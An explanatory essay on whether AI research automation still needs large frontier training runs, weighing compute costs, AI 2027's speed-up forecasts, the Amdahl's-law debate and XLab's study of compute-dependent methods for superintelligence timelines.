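# Whether discoveries made on small AI models still need large training runs, and what that means for how soon superintelligence could arrive

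## How a discovery on a small model becomes a large one

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, a procedure adjusts the weights to improve that prediction slightly, and this repeats over trillions of words. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few other companies train the most capable models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), and one large run uses those chips for weeks or months.

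Models get better because developers put more computing power, or compute, into training and because they find better methods. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use "software" for everything apart from the hardware, including the model's structure, the training procedure, the choice of data and the tools that a finished model can call on.

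Researchers look for new methods mostly on small models, where tests are cheap, and then spend heavily on a large training run to build what they found into a product. AI systems now do a growing part of this research. If they come to do all of it, they could think up and test ideas far faster than people do, but the large runs would still take time. How soon superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) could follow depends a good deal on how many large runs are needed first, and forecasters disagree on the number.

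### One idea, from first test to finished model

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, such as multiplications. Each operation is one FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. Real training is slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) calculate the chip-hours a run needs by dividing its FLOP by the chip's top hourly speed times the share of that speed which training achieves. They assume a share of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The calculations below use 25 per cent and $2.

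Suppose a researcher thinks of a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. In this hypothetical example, the researcher trains two small models that differ only in the optimiser, using 10²¹ FLOP for each, and compares their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new method's result. If the old optimiser needs 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the loss that the new one reaches with 10²¹, the gain is 1.3.

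A gain at one small size could be a fluke, or could vanish in a bigger model. So the researcher repeats the comparison with ten times the compute, then a hundred times, to see whether the gain follows a trend. A scaling law describes such a trend. It is a regular relationship between the compute used to train a model and the model's performance, in which loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the remaining avoidable loss, a thousandfold increase removes about 27 per cent of it. The researcher fits one curve to the runs with the old optimiser and another to the runs with the new one, then uses them to predict how both would perform at a size nobody has yet trained. Eth and Davidson recount that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 this way, from models that had used less than a thousandth of its compute.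 But a scaling law is only a curve fitted to past measurements, and it may not hold for larger models.

Before committing to its largest training run, a developer may pay for a near-frontier experiment, a test that uses a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest final runs of its day. By then the new optimiser is one of many changes in the recipe, and changes that help separately can interfere with each other. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to know the method is right before it bets on a long and costly pretraining run.

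The final training run comes next. It starts with pretraining, the long stage in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of data. This run mostly applies the optimiser and adds only a little to the research on it, a single data point on whether the loss matched the value predicted from the curve.

A freshly pretrained model continues texts, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, so Denain and Wu assume the chips run at a lower share of their top speed. Developers also find out at this stage whether a model that predicts text better is more useful, which it may not be. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a very large pretrained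 model, and Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

In round figures the path looks like this. The chip counts are illustrative, and the times and costs follow from Denain and Wu's formula.

| Step | FLOP | Chips | Time | Cost | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
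| Small test | 10²¹ | 64 | 18 hours | $2,200 | Whether the new method beats the old one at all |
| Medium test | 10²³ | 1,000 | 5 days | $225,000 | Whether the gain survives an increase in size |
| Near-frontier experiment | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50,000 | 47 days | $110 million | Whether the whole recipe works together |
| Final run, pretraining | 5 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 117 days | $1.1 billion | Whether the forecast was right |
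| Post-training | Varies widely | Varies | Varies | Varies | Whether the model is useful |

The small test costs one five-hundred-thousandth as much as the final run, so a laboratory can afford thousands of failed small tests but hardly any failed final runs.

Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses for research runs, rather than for final training runs or serving users. If a company has a million chips and uses 300,000 for tests, 200,000 for a final run and 500,000 to serve customers, its experiment compute is 300,000 chips. Denain and Wu also count generating artificial training data and training models that are never released among the costs that come before a final run. They find that final runs made up a minority of research spending at all three companies they examined.

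### Counting progress in doublings

Once the optimiser is in use, every later run gets more out of the same chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP.

A software doubling is a doubling of what a fixed amount of compute achieves. If 10²⁶ FLOP now gives a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods, software has doubled once. Efficiency is the wrong measure for improvements that give a model an ability that no amount of compute could give it before. Eth and Davidson count such an improvement as one doubling if it raises the total thinking AI systems can do by as much as a doubling of efficiency would.

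*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, training efficiency doubled about every nine months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, cited by Eth and Davidson, was a doubling every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The two estimates are close, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and methods that reach its level 700 times faster may not speed up a frontier run by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would allow for such dependence on scale.

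### How large the largest runs are

The best figures for training compute come from outsiders such as Epoch AI. Epoch calculates compute from the number of chips and the length of the run where it can find them, or from the size of the model and its training data. Where a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch infers compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this last method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and xAI's Grok-3 (early 2025) took 4.6 × 10²⁶. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶, which it labels speculative. It gives no estimate for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

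The largest training run with a published estimate in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That summary predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Astra its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, but OpenAI gave no FLOP figure. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run took 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion, but names no source for the duration.

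Astra's training compute can still be roughly estimated. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* relays a post by Nvidia's chief executive that places the chips in the company's Grace Blackwell generation. Each such chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the usual 16-bit precision. With Infobae's duration and Denain and Wu's 15 to 35 per cent, 100,000 of them would perform between 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Lower-precision arithmetic could raise that, perhaps doubling it. So Astra was probably of the same order as Grok 4, which would be a little surprising, because Epoch AI finds that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run in September 2026 would be more than six times the size of Grok 4. Either growth has slowed, the reported duration is wrong, or a larger run has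 gone unreported, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

Developers rarely disclose the size or cost of their training runs, and what they do disclose is vague. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, in a correction that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. A newer model doesn't always have a larger final training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably used more in total once experiments are included.

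### Why a fixed stock of chips makes the question sharp

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own methods, while the stock of chips stays the same. Eth and Davidson explain this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency with which AI runs. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

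In the toy model, each finished paper immediately adds more researchers, without anyone running experiments or training a new model. Eth and Davidson then treat these two steps as the main obstacles to an explosion, because experiments need chips and each new generation of AI could take months to train.

When the stock of chips is fixed, experiments and final training runs compete for it with the AI researchers, which are programs that also need chips to run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to research and training and the other half to serving users. On the same split, some 870,000 chips would be available for research, and the final run in the table above would take almost a quarter of them for four months. Eth and Davidson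 estimate that the compute used to train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have to choose between training better AI researchers for later and running many more of the current ones now.

For now, growth in computing power hides most of this conflict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so every use could expand at once. But the AI researchers' share may not stay small for long. According to an October 2026 note listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

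### Three questions that often run together

"Progress depends on large runs" can mean several things, and it is easy to confuse arguments for one meaning with arguments for another.

The claim that discoveries still need large training runs can mean that researchers need a large run to find a better method and to trust it. For an optimiser, they may well not need one, provided the trends seen in small runs continue at larger scale. This is less clear for a method that teaches a model to carry out week-long projects, because researchers can't measure the method's effect on a model too weak to do an hour's work.

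Saying that a discovery needs a large training run can also mean that it needs one before anyone can use it. A new optimiser doesn't improve existing models. To benefit from it, a developer has to retrain, which means training a new model that incorporates what researchers have discovered since the last one. A better prompt works on an existing model immediately. A new post-training method requires further training, but that training can start from a model the developer already has.

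It can also be a claim that large training runs must be repeated. Perhaps one generation of AI researchers could make enough discoveries to combine in a single run. Or perhaps they would run out of ideas within their reach, and only their successors, once trained, could go further. In that case, every generation would need months of training, even if each discovery came from a small model and took almost no compute.

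Forecasters disagree about how much of the progress toward superintelligence will require large training runs. Some think AI researchers can discover nearly everything they need on small models, so that one or two large runs combining those discoveries would be enough. Others think large runs are necessary throughout the search, because the benefits of many methods appear only near full size or because each generation of AI has to be built before it can discover what the next one needs. Others expect many of the gains to come from post-training, better tools and direct changes to existing models, without a new large run.

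## The case that one or two large runs would be enough

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence arrives nine months after AI has mastered coding. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), software engineer Steve Newman doubted that research could speed up so much. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole process can go at most ten times faster.

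A commenter under Newman's post compared AI research to the development of aircraft. At the pace of evolution, a flying machine 50,000 times as heavy as the largest bird should take millions of years to develop, but people built one far sooner because they never considered methods that slow. AI researchers that think much faster than humans might likewise ignore any technique that needs months of experiments. They could train very small models very quickly, find many methods that also work on large models, and then need only "one or two large training runs to implement it all". The commenter thought there was a big chance of this, but also a big chance that progress would be slow and Newman would be right.

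The analogy supports a fast search better than it supports a small number of large runs. The Wright brothers tested small wings in a wind tunnel before building their aeroplane, but getting from there to a modern airliner took decades and many full-size aircraft.

### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. AI researchers can test many ideas cheaply. The dispute here is about how much compute the search uses in total, because thousands of small tests and some larger ones add up.
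2. Enough of the ideas that work on small models also work on large ones. Critics doubt that gains stay the same as models grow, and that small runs can show in advance which gains will last.
3. The ideas work together. Some people who expect large runs throughout the search think that clashes between methods show up only near full size.
4. One large run can build all of the ideas into a model. How much this costs in time depends on how long the run takes and whether it succeeds at the first attempt. Other forecasters think many improvements don't need a new large run at all.
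5. The resulting model is superintelligent, or close enough that one more run would finish the job. If the first AI researchers run out of ideas long before that, developers have to retrain again and again.

A made-up example shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose superintelligence takes a million times the effective compute of today's largest run, and each successful idea has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3. Then 53 successful ideas are enough, because 1.3⁵³ is about a million. If one idea in a hundred succeeds, the AI researchers have to test 5,300. Each test compares a run using the old method with a run using the new one. At 10²¹ FLOP per run, the tests take about 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and repeating the 200 most promising ones at 10²³ FLOP per run adds 4 × 10²⁵. The whole search uses about a tenth as much compute as a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

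But small changes to premise 2 or 3 greatly reduce the result. If each idea's gain of 1.3 on a small model shrinks to 1.1 on a large one, the combined gain from the same 53 ideas is about 160 instead of a million. If the gains hold up but only 26 of the ideas work together, the combined gain is about 900.

The commenter's evidence for premise 2 was that the best small models, such as DeepSeek's, already outperform old large ones. This shows that methods have improved a lot, but some of the small models' gains come from earlier large runs, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation).

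Premise 5 depends on how much better software can get. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland compare two economic models of AI progress. By default, Epoch AI's model, GATE, limits software to 10,000 times its current efficiency, while a 2023 model by Tom Davidson allows a factor of 10¹². With the lower limit, the million in the example is impossible, however many ideas the AI researchers test. Kokotajlo and Lifland think 10,000 is far too low. They also argue that measures of efficiency miss abilities that older methods could never have produced with any amount of compute. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still not play as well as the best chess programs.

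### How far better research taste could go

Premise 1 is easier to believe if AIs doing AI research waste fewer experiments than people do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the thread under Newman's post that they would waste far fewer. He first set aside the problem of tasks that AI can't speed up. AI 2027 defines its superhuman AI researcher as much faster than the best human and at least as good at practically every part of the job, so no step has to wait for a person. Greenblatt expected that in pure mathematics, which hardly needs computers, a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, would speed up progress more than a thousandfold. AI research differs because experiments need chips, so he thought the question was how much more AIs could learn than people from the same chips.

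His answer relied on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses compute ten times as effectively as the median employee. An AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would use compute 100 times as effectively as the best employee, because the gap is a ratio and doubling it means multiplying by ten twice.

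Kokotajlo and Lifland use the "twice" to define one of their milestones, not to predict that anyone will build such an AI. The ten is a guess, and squaring it magnifies any error. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times faster, or 3.25 times if only research taste improved. Squaring those figures gives about 39 and 11, which are still large but well short of 100. Eight friends are also a tiny sample, and it's hard to separate a top researcher's taste from luck, or from the extra chips and colleagues that come with success.

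The next assumption is that improvements in taste keep bringing the same gains beyond the human range. Greenblatt thought this reasonable because he saw no sign of a slowdown within that range. Kokotajlo and Lifland go further and guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people. They call their reasoning about those limits highly speculative, and compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

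The gains from taste could stop much sooner in one area, the choice of experiments. If one experiment in 20 at a company leads to an improvement, an AI that always picked the right experiment would be 20 times better at choosing, and that is the most it could gain from choice alone. Any further gain has to come from learning more from each experiment or running it with less compute. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* breaks a hypothetical 2,500-fold speed-up into choices ten times better, five times as much learned from each experiment, a doubling from avoiding bugs, and 25 times less compute per experiment. The compute saving, which is the largest factor, is available only if smaller experiments can replace larger ones, so relying on it already assumes much of premise 2.

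A commenter on Newman's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, tries to make large speed-ups more intuitive by imagining a company with as much compute as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, all mediocre and 100 times slower than normal. That company would surely make much slower progress, the commenter argues, so far better and faster researchers should make much faster progress. The comparison isn't quite symmetrical, because the slow company would leave most of its chips idle. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe today's companies as keeping their chips busy, with one team's experiments running while another team writes code. A faster workforce can't get much more use out of chips that are already running, so most of the gain would have to come from better experiments.

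Greenblatt thought AI 2027's speed-ups were too high and expected somewhat slower progress, with a substantial chance of much slower progress. His argument also covers only experiments. Using experiment compute 100 times more efficiently would shorten the search, but the final run would still take as long.

### AI 2027's milestones and speed-ups

Kokotajlo and Lifland turn these ideas into a forecast. They start from a superhuman coder, which they assume arrives in March 2027, and estimate how long each later milestone would take if humans did all the research with a fixed supply of chips. They then divide each estimate by a speed-up factor that rises as the AI improves. A factor of 5 means one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

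| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Time to next milestone, humans only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the best human researcher's work, faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
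| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | | |

The times are medians, except for the four-year figure, which leaves out a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Medians can't be added together to get the total, and the forecast for the whole progression is about a year. The 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

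The 5 is the product of several guesses. When coding takes almost no time, a company can temporarily give all its chips to its most promising project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They estimate further factors of 1.2 to 2 each for smaller experiments and less waste, and 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They also include a small reduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The product is about 5.8, which they lower to 5.

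To get 25, they imagine researchers working 30 times faster with the same chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought, which they estimate cuts the gain from 30 to about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers triples this, and making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They then deduct for lack of diversity, which leaves 26. A separate estimate, based on interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies, gives 24. A third method gave 417, which they set aside as too high. The 250 is 25 multiplied by ten, which is roughly the square of the 3.25 from their survey. The 2,000 is that 250 multiplied by eight.

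They leave out growth in compute because a better algorithm can improve the next AI almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in large numbers. The comparison with chips is fair, but "almost at once" still includes the time it takes to train the next AI. A 117-day pretraining run is nearly twice as long as the two months in the table's last step, and only about three such runs would fit into the whole year. So the median forecast is plausible only if large runs are few or short, or if much of the improvement doesn't depend on them. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say how many runs they expect, but they picture a company using most of its chips for one big ongoing run, with teams adding ideas that pass smaller tests.

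They also write that some research loses most of its value when researchers shrink the experiments. They give a 30 per cent chance that turning a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher would take much more training compute with existing algorithms, for example because teams of AI agents have to practise on research projects that last for simulated years. In that case, better algorithms would first have to reduce the compute needed.

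The forecasters have since become more cautious. A May 2025 note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) moved Lifland's dates for the superhuman coder somewhat later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original model and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because its designers now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. Kokotajlo and Lifland also added a warning that their original forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. These revisions mainly change when the process starts, and we can't infer much from them about how many large runs would follow.

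### Breakthroughs on a handful of chips

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies already had so much compute that they might not need much more to prove an idea. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his historical argument, in which AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, then an age of scaling, and would enter another age of research from 2026.

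His examples were AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. AlexNet's creators trained it on two GPUs. The transformer's inventors used between 8 and 64 per experiment, which Sutskever equated to about two of today's GPUs. That is roughly right, since 64 P100s, Nvidia's best chips of that era, had a little more computing power than one H100. He added that the work behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, may not have been especially compute-heavy either.

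These examples are weaker evidence than they look. AlexNet was one of the largest networks of its kind in 2012, so training it on two GPUs was already a large run, and no bigger final run followed. The transformer fits the argument better, but its inventors couldn't tell from their experiments how well it would work at today's sizes. Patel made this objection in the interview, saying that the transformer took over because people validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Picking famous successes also leaves out the ideas that looked just as good on a few GPUs and then failed on more.

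Sutskever has a stake in the answer, because his company had raised only $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever replied that his rivals spread their compute over many projects and products, and that his company had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was right. But he accepted that more compute helps in building the best possible system. His position is close to premise 1, that discovery takes little compute, and it allows for a very large final run.

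Sutskever's view also makes premise 5 easier to satisfy. He suggests that a superintelligence could start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. If so, the large run would only have to produce an exceptional learner. It would learn its remaining skills from experience after the run, if somebody finds a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people do. Sutskever said he had ideas about how to do this but wouldn't discuss them in public.

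## The case that large runs are needed throughout

Newman didn't accept the aeroplane analogy. In a reply under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he wrote that training a leading model involves a broad range of activities, and finding better algorithms covers only some of them. An AI that trained very small models very quickly might discover methods that improve some aspects of a model but not other important ones. He thought this would be valuable but wouldn't speed up overall progress by a very large factor.

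### Everything else that goes into a model

Newman's list of other activities includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, safety testing, and "vibe checks", in which people try a model out informally. He expected the list to grow. Fields such as law and business planning may each need their own ways of producing training data and judging answers, probably with help from experts. If a company can't tell whether a model's answers to subjective questions have improved, faster progress elsewhere won't help it much with those questions.

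Under Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays at its old speed, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 per cent of the work. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and no real help with the last ten, those ten make up at least 1 per cent of the work, so progress can go at most 100 times faster.

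AI 2027's later speed-ups require almost all of the work to go faster than human speed. For a 250-fold speed-up, at most 0.4 per cent of the work can stay at human speed. The limit for a 2,000-fold speed-up is 0.05 per cent, which is half the share of one of Newman's smallest activities.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to answer this objection in advance. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments superbly but implements them no faster than people do. If implementation takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two, but the gain could be larger because researchers would need fewer experiments if they were well chosen. Newman accepted this to some extent, but objected that progress is not simply the product of two factors, and that good choices in one activity can't make up for slowness in all the others. For example, choosing better experiments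 doesn't speed up a safety test.

Greenblatt's reply relied on AI 2027's definition of a superhuman AI researcher, which leaves no slow tasks for people to do. Such a researcher works 30 times as fast as a person, so even if it were only as good as people at the ten activities Newman considered hard to speed up, it would finish them 30 times sooner. That raises the limit on the speedup from 100 times to 3,000 times. Greenblatt thought only compute could make the limit much lower.

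Newman answered that even a large number of very fast AIs might not achieve much if they chose experiments badly. Greenblatt replied that such AIs wouldn't yet count as superhuman researchers, so Newman's real disagreement was about how long it would take to build AIs that did, and Newman agreed.

In his follow-up post, he also conceded that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean the work of people with that job title, when AI 2027 meant practically everything that goes into a better model. He withdrew his prediction that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and said he might instead increase his estimate of the time needed to reach the early ones. He still found the very high speed-ups hard to believe, but admitted that he had no strong evidence and that his intuition could be wrong. He wanted somebody to write a full account of what goes into making a model, because he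 knew of none.

Greenblatt won this exchange partly because AI 2027 defines what the AI can do, but some steps depend on more than thinking. Another commenter under Newman's post described the physical work in a large training run, in which technicians lay out the network, check the servers and replace the GPUs and cables that fail. An AI without a body can't do this work, however good its research is. A small test on chips that are already running needs much less of it, so the steps that remain slow are mostly in the large runs.

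The final training run also takes time. Suppose a company spends four months of each year on that run and eight months on everything else. If AI made everything else instantaneous, the company could train three generations of models a year instead of one. Each generation might include far more discoveries than before, so the length of the run limits how often a new model appears but not how much better it is than the last. Newman's argument therefore matters most if progress needs many generations, which the argument doesn't establish.

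Newman also suggested that if AI gave at least modest help with a steadily widening range of research tasks, it would be a sign that his objections weren't holding progress back. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, comes close to a record of this. According to its figures, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

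This help is broad and arrived quickly, but Anthropic measured itself, and its figures show who does the work rather than how much sooner it gets done. The company has also run into the kind of limit Newman expected. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which covers Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that human review of Claude's code has become the constraint, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic could remove the constraint by letting AI review the code, but people would then know less about what the code does.

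### A study of which advances need scale

If Greenblatt is right, the remaining question is about compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that compute may well hold back AI researchers if progress depends on frontier-scale experiments, but much less so if they can learn what they need from smaller ones.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an attempt to find out whether improvements to language models depend on large amounts of compute. Josephson and four colleagues at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, sorted the improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help small models and continue to help as models grow. Compute-dependent improvements help only with a lot of compute, and do little for small models or even harm them.

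The preprint *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts methods mostly by reading about published model families, including the early GPTs, Llama and DeepSeek, and noting which methods appeared only in the largest models and which appeared at every size. It also estimates each method's compute-equivalent gain, mostly from other researchers' results.

| Method | What it does | Estimated gain | XLab's group |
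|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets each word in a text draw directly on other words, through a step called attention | 10–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | Divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each word | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Lets each word draw on only some of the others | 4.84 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Reduces how much a model must read from memory as it writes | 1 in training, 12.1 in writing text | Dependent |
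| FlashAttention | Rearranges attention so that chips wait less for data | 2–4 | Independent |
| RoPE | Tells the model how far apart words are | 1.7 | Independent |
| LayerNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.67 | Independent |

Some of these estimates are rough. The 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's similarly capable Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million. DeepSeek used weaker chips, which would make the true gain larger, but the estimate also includes savings from several other new methods DeepSeek used.

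The team then ran its own tests on a smaller version of GPT-2, with about 165 million weights instead of 1.5 billion. It trained a baseline model, added one method at a time, and measured how much sooner each new version reached the baseline's loss. LayerNorm helped most, with a gain of a little over 2x, and RoPE gave about 1.5x. FlashAttention left the loss unchanged but shortened training from 330 minutes to 250. Multi-query attention gave no gain.

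LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5x. This is slightly more than their separate gains multiplied together, so at least at this size, the three methods didn't reduce each other's gains. An early version of the preprint gives 3.0x to 3.1x, apparently because the team multiplied the number of training steps by how busy the chips were, without allowing for the shorter training time. That understates the gain from FlashAttention, because it keeps the chips busier. Correcting the error gives about 3.5x.

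Josephson credited compute-dependent methods with perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain so far and called compute-independent ones "small peanuts" by comparison. If so, AI researchers limited to small models would miss almost all of the gains.

He doesn't show how he arrived at 99 per cent, but the preprint's estimates can produce a similar number. The training gains of the compute-dependent methods multiply to between 340 and 2,700, and those of the other three to between 6 and 11. The first product is 97 per cent or more of the sum of the two. But successive gains multiply, so adding the products exaggerates the difference. The compute-dependent methods contributed about 8 to 11 software doublings and the others 2.5 to 3.5, which puts the compute-dependent share at 71 to 82 per cent. That is most of the progress, but it leaves a substantial share that researchers could find using small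 models.

A list of famous methods probably also leaves out many small gains. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that leading companies frequently find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and occasionally about 10x. Thirteen gains of 1.2x multiply to slightly more than 10x. Small gains could therefore matter as much as the rare large ones if companies find them often enough, and few of them would appear in a survey of published models.

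### Where the biggest advances were first found

Josephson wrote that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A critic replied online that this was false because researchers first developed the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. At the 25 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, one H100 performs that many operations in about 11 hours. A final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 50 million times as large.

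The preprint's own figures largely support the critic. The smaller original transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and the larger took 2.3 × 10¹⁹, slightly above the critic's round number. Both already outperformed older designs, so the transformer doesn't fit XLab's definition of compute-dependent, even if its advantage grew in bigger models. Moving it to the other group reduces the compute-dependent share of doublings to between 36 and 50 per cent.

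These experiments weren't small for their time, however. In 2017, 10¹⁹ FLOP was a normal amount of compute for training one of the best translation systems, so the transformer's inventors were testing it at roughly full size for the job they had in mind. But the design went on working in runs millions of times larger, which does help the critic's case.

According to the preprint, researchers had practical versions of mixture-of-experts before models grew much larger, and saw similar benefits in experiments about a thousand times smaller per word than later ones. DeepSeek tested its own version in a model with 2 billion weights and eventually used it in one with 671 billion. It did this with limited access to the best chips, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only companies with enormous amounts of compute can find such methods.

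Multi-query attention is the weakest of XLab's examples. For each new word a model writes, it has to reread stored information about all the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shrinks that store. This makes a finished model cheaper to run but isn't meant to lower training loss. XLab tested it on training loss, found no gain and counted this as support for the classification. But the preprint also cites measurements from 2019, when researchers were trying the method mainly on small models. The time to write each word fragment fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, so the benefit was visible from the start. The critic suggested that people may not have cared much about running costs at the time. Anyone who did could have worked out the saving for a large model from the amount of memory it reads, without training one.

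Multi-query attention was also the only compute-dependent method in the first round of tests. Those tests therefore confirmed that three methods help small models, but they gave almost no evidence about methods that don't. In a later version of the preprint, the team added sparse attention and trained models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. That fits XLab's theory, although matching the baseline is far short of a gain of 4.84. It also supports the critic's view, because the team noticed the trend using two very small models.

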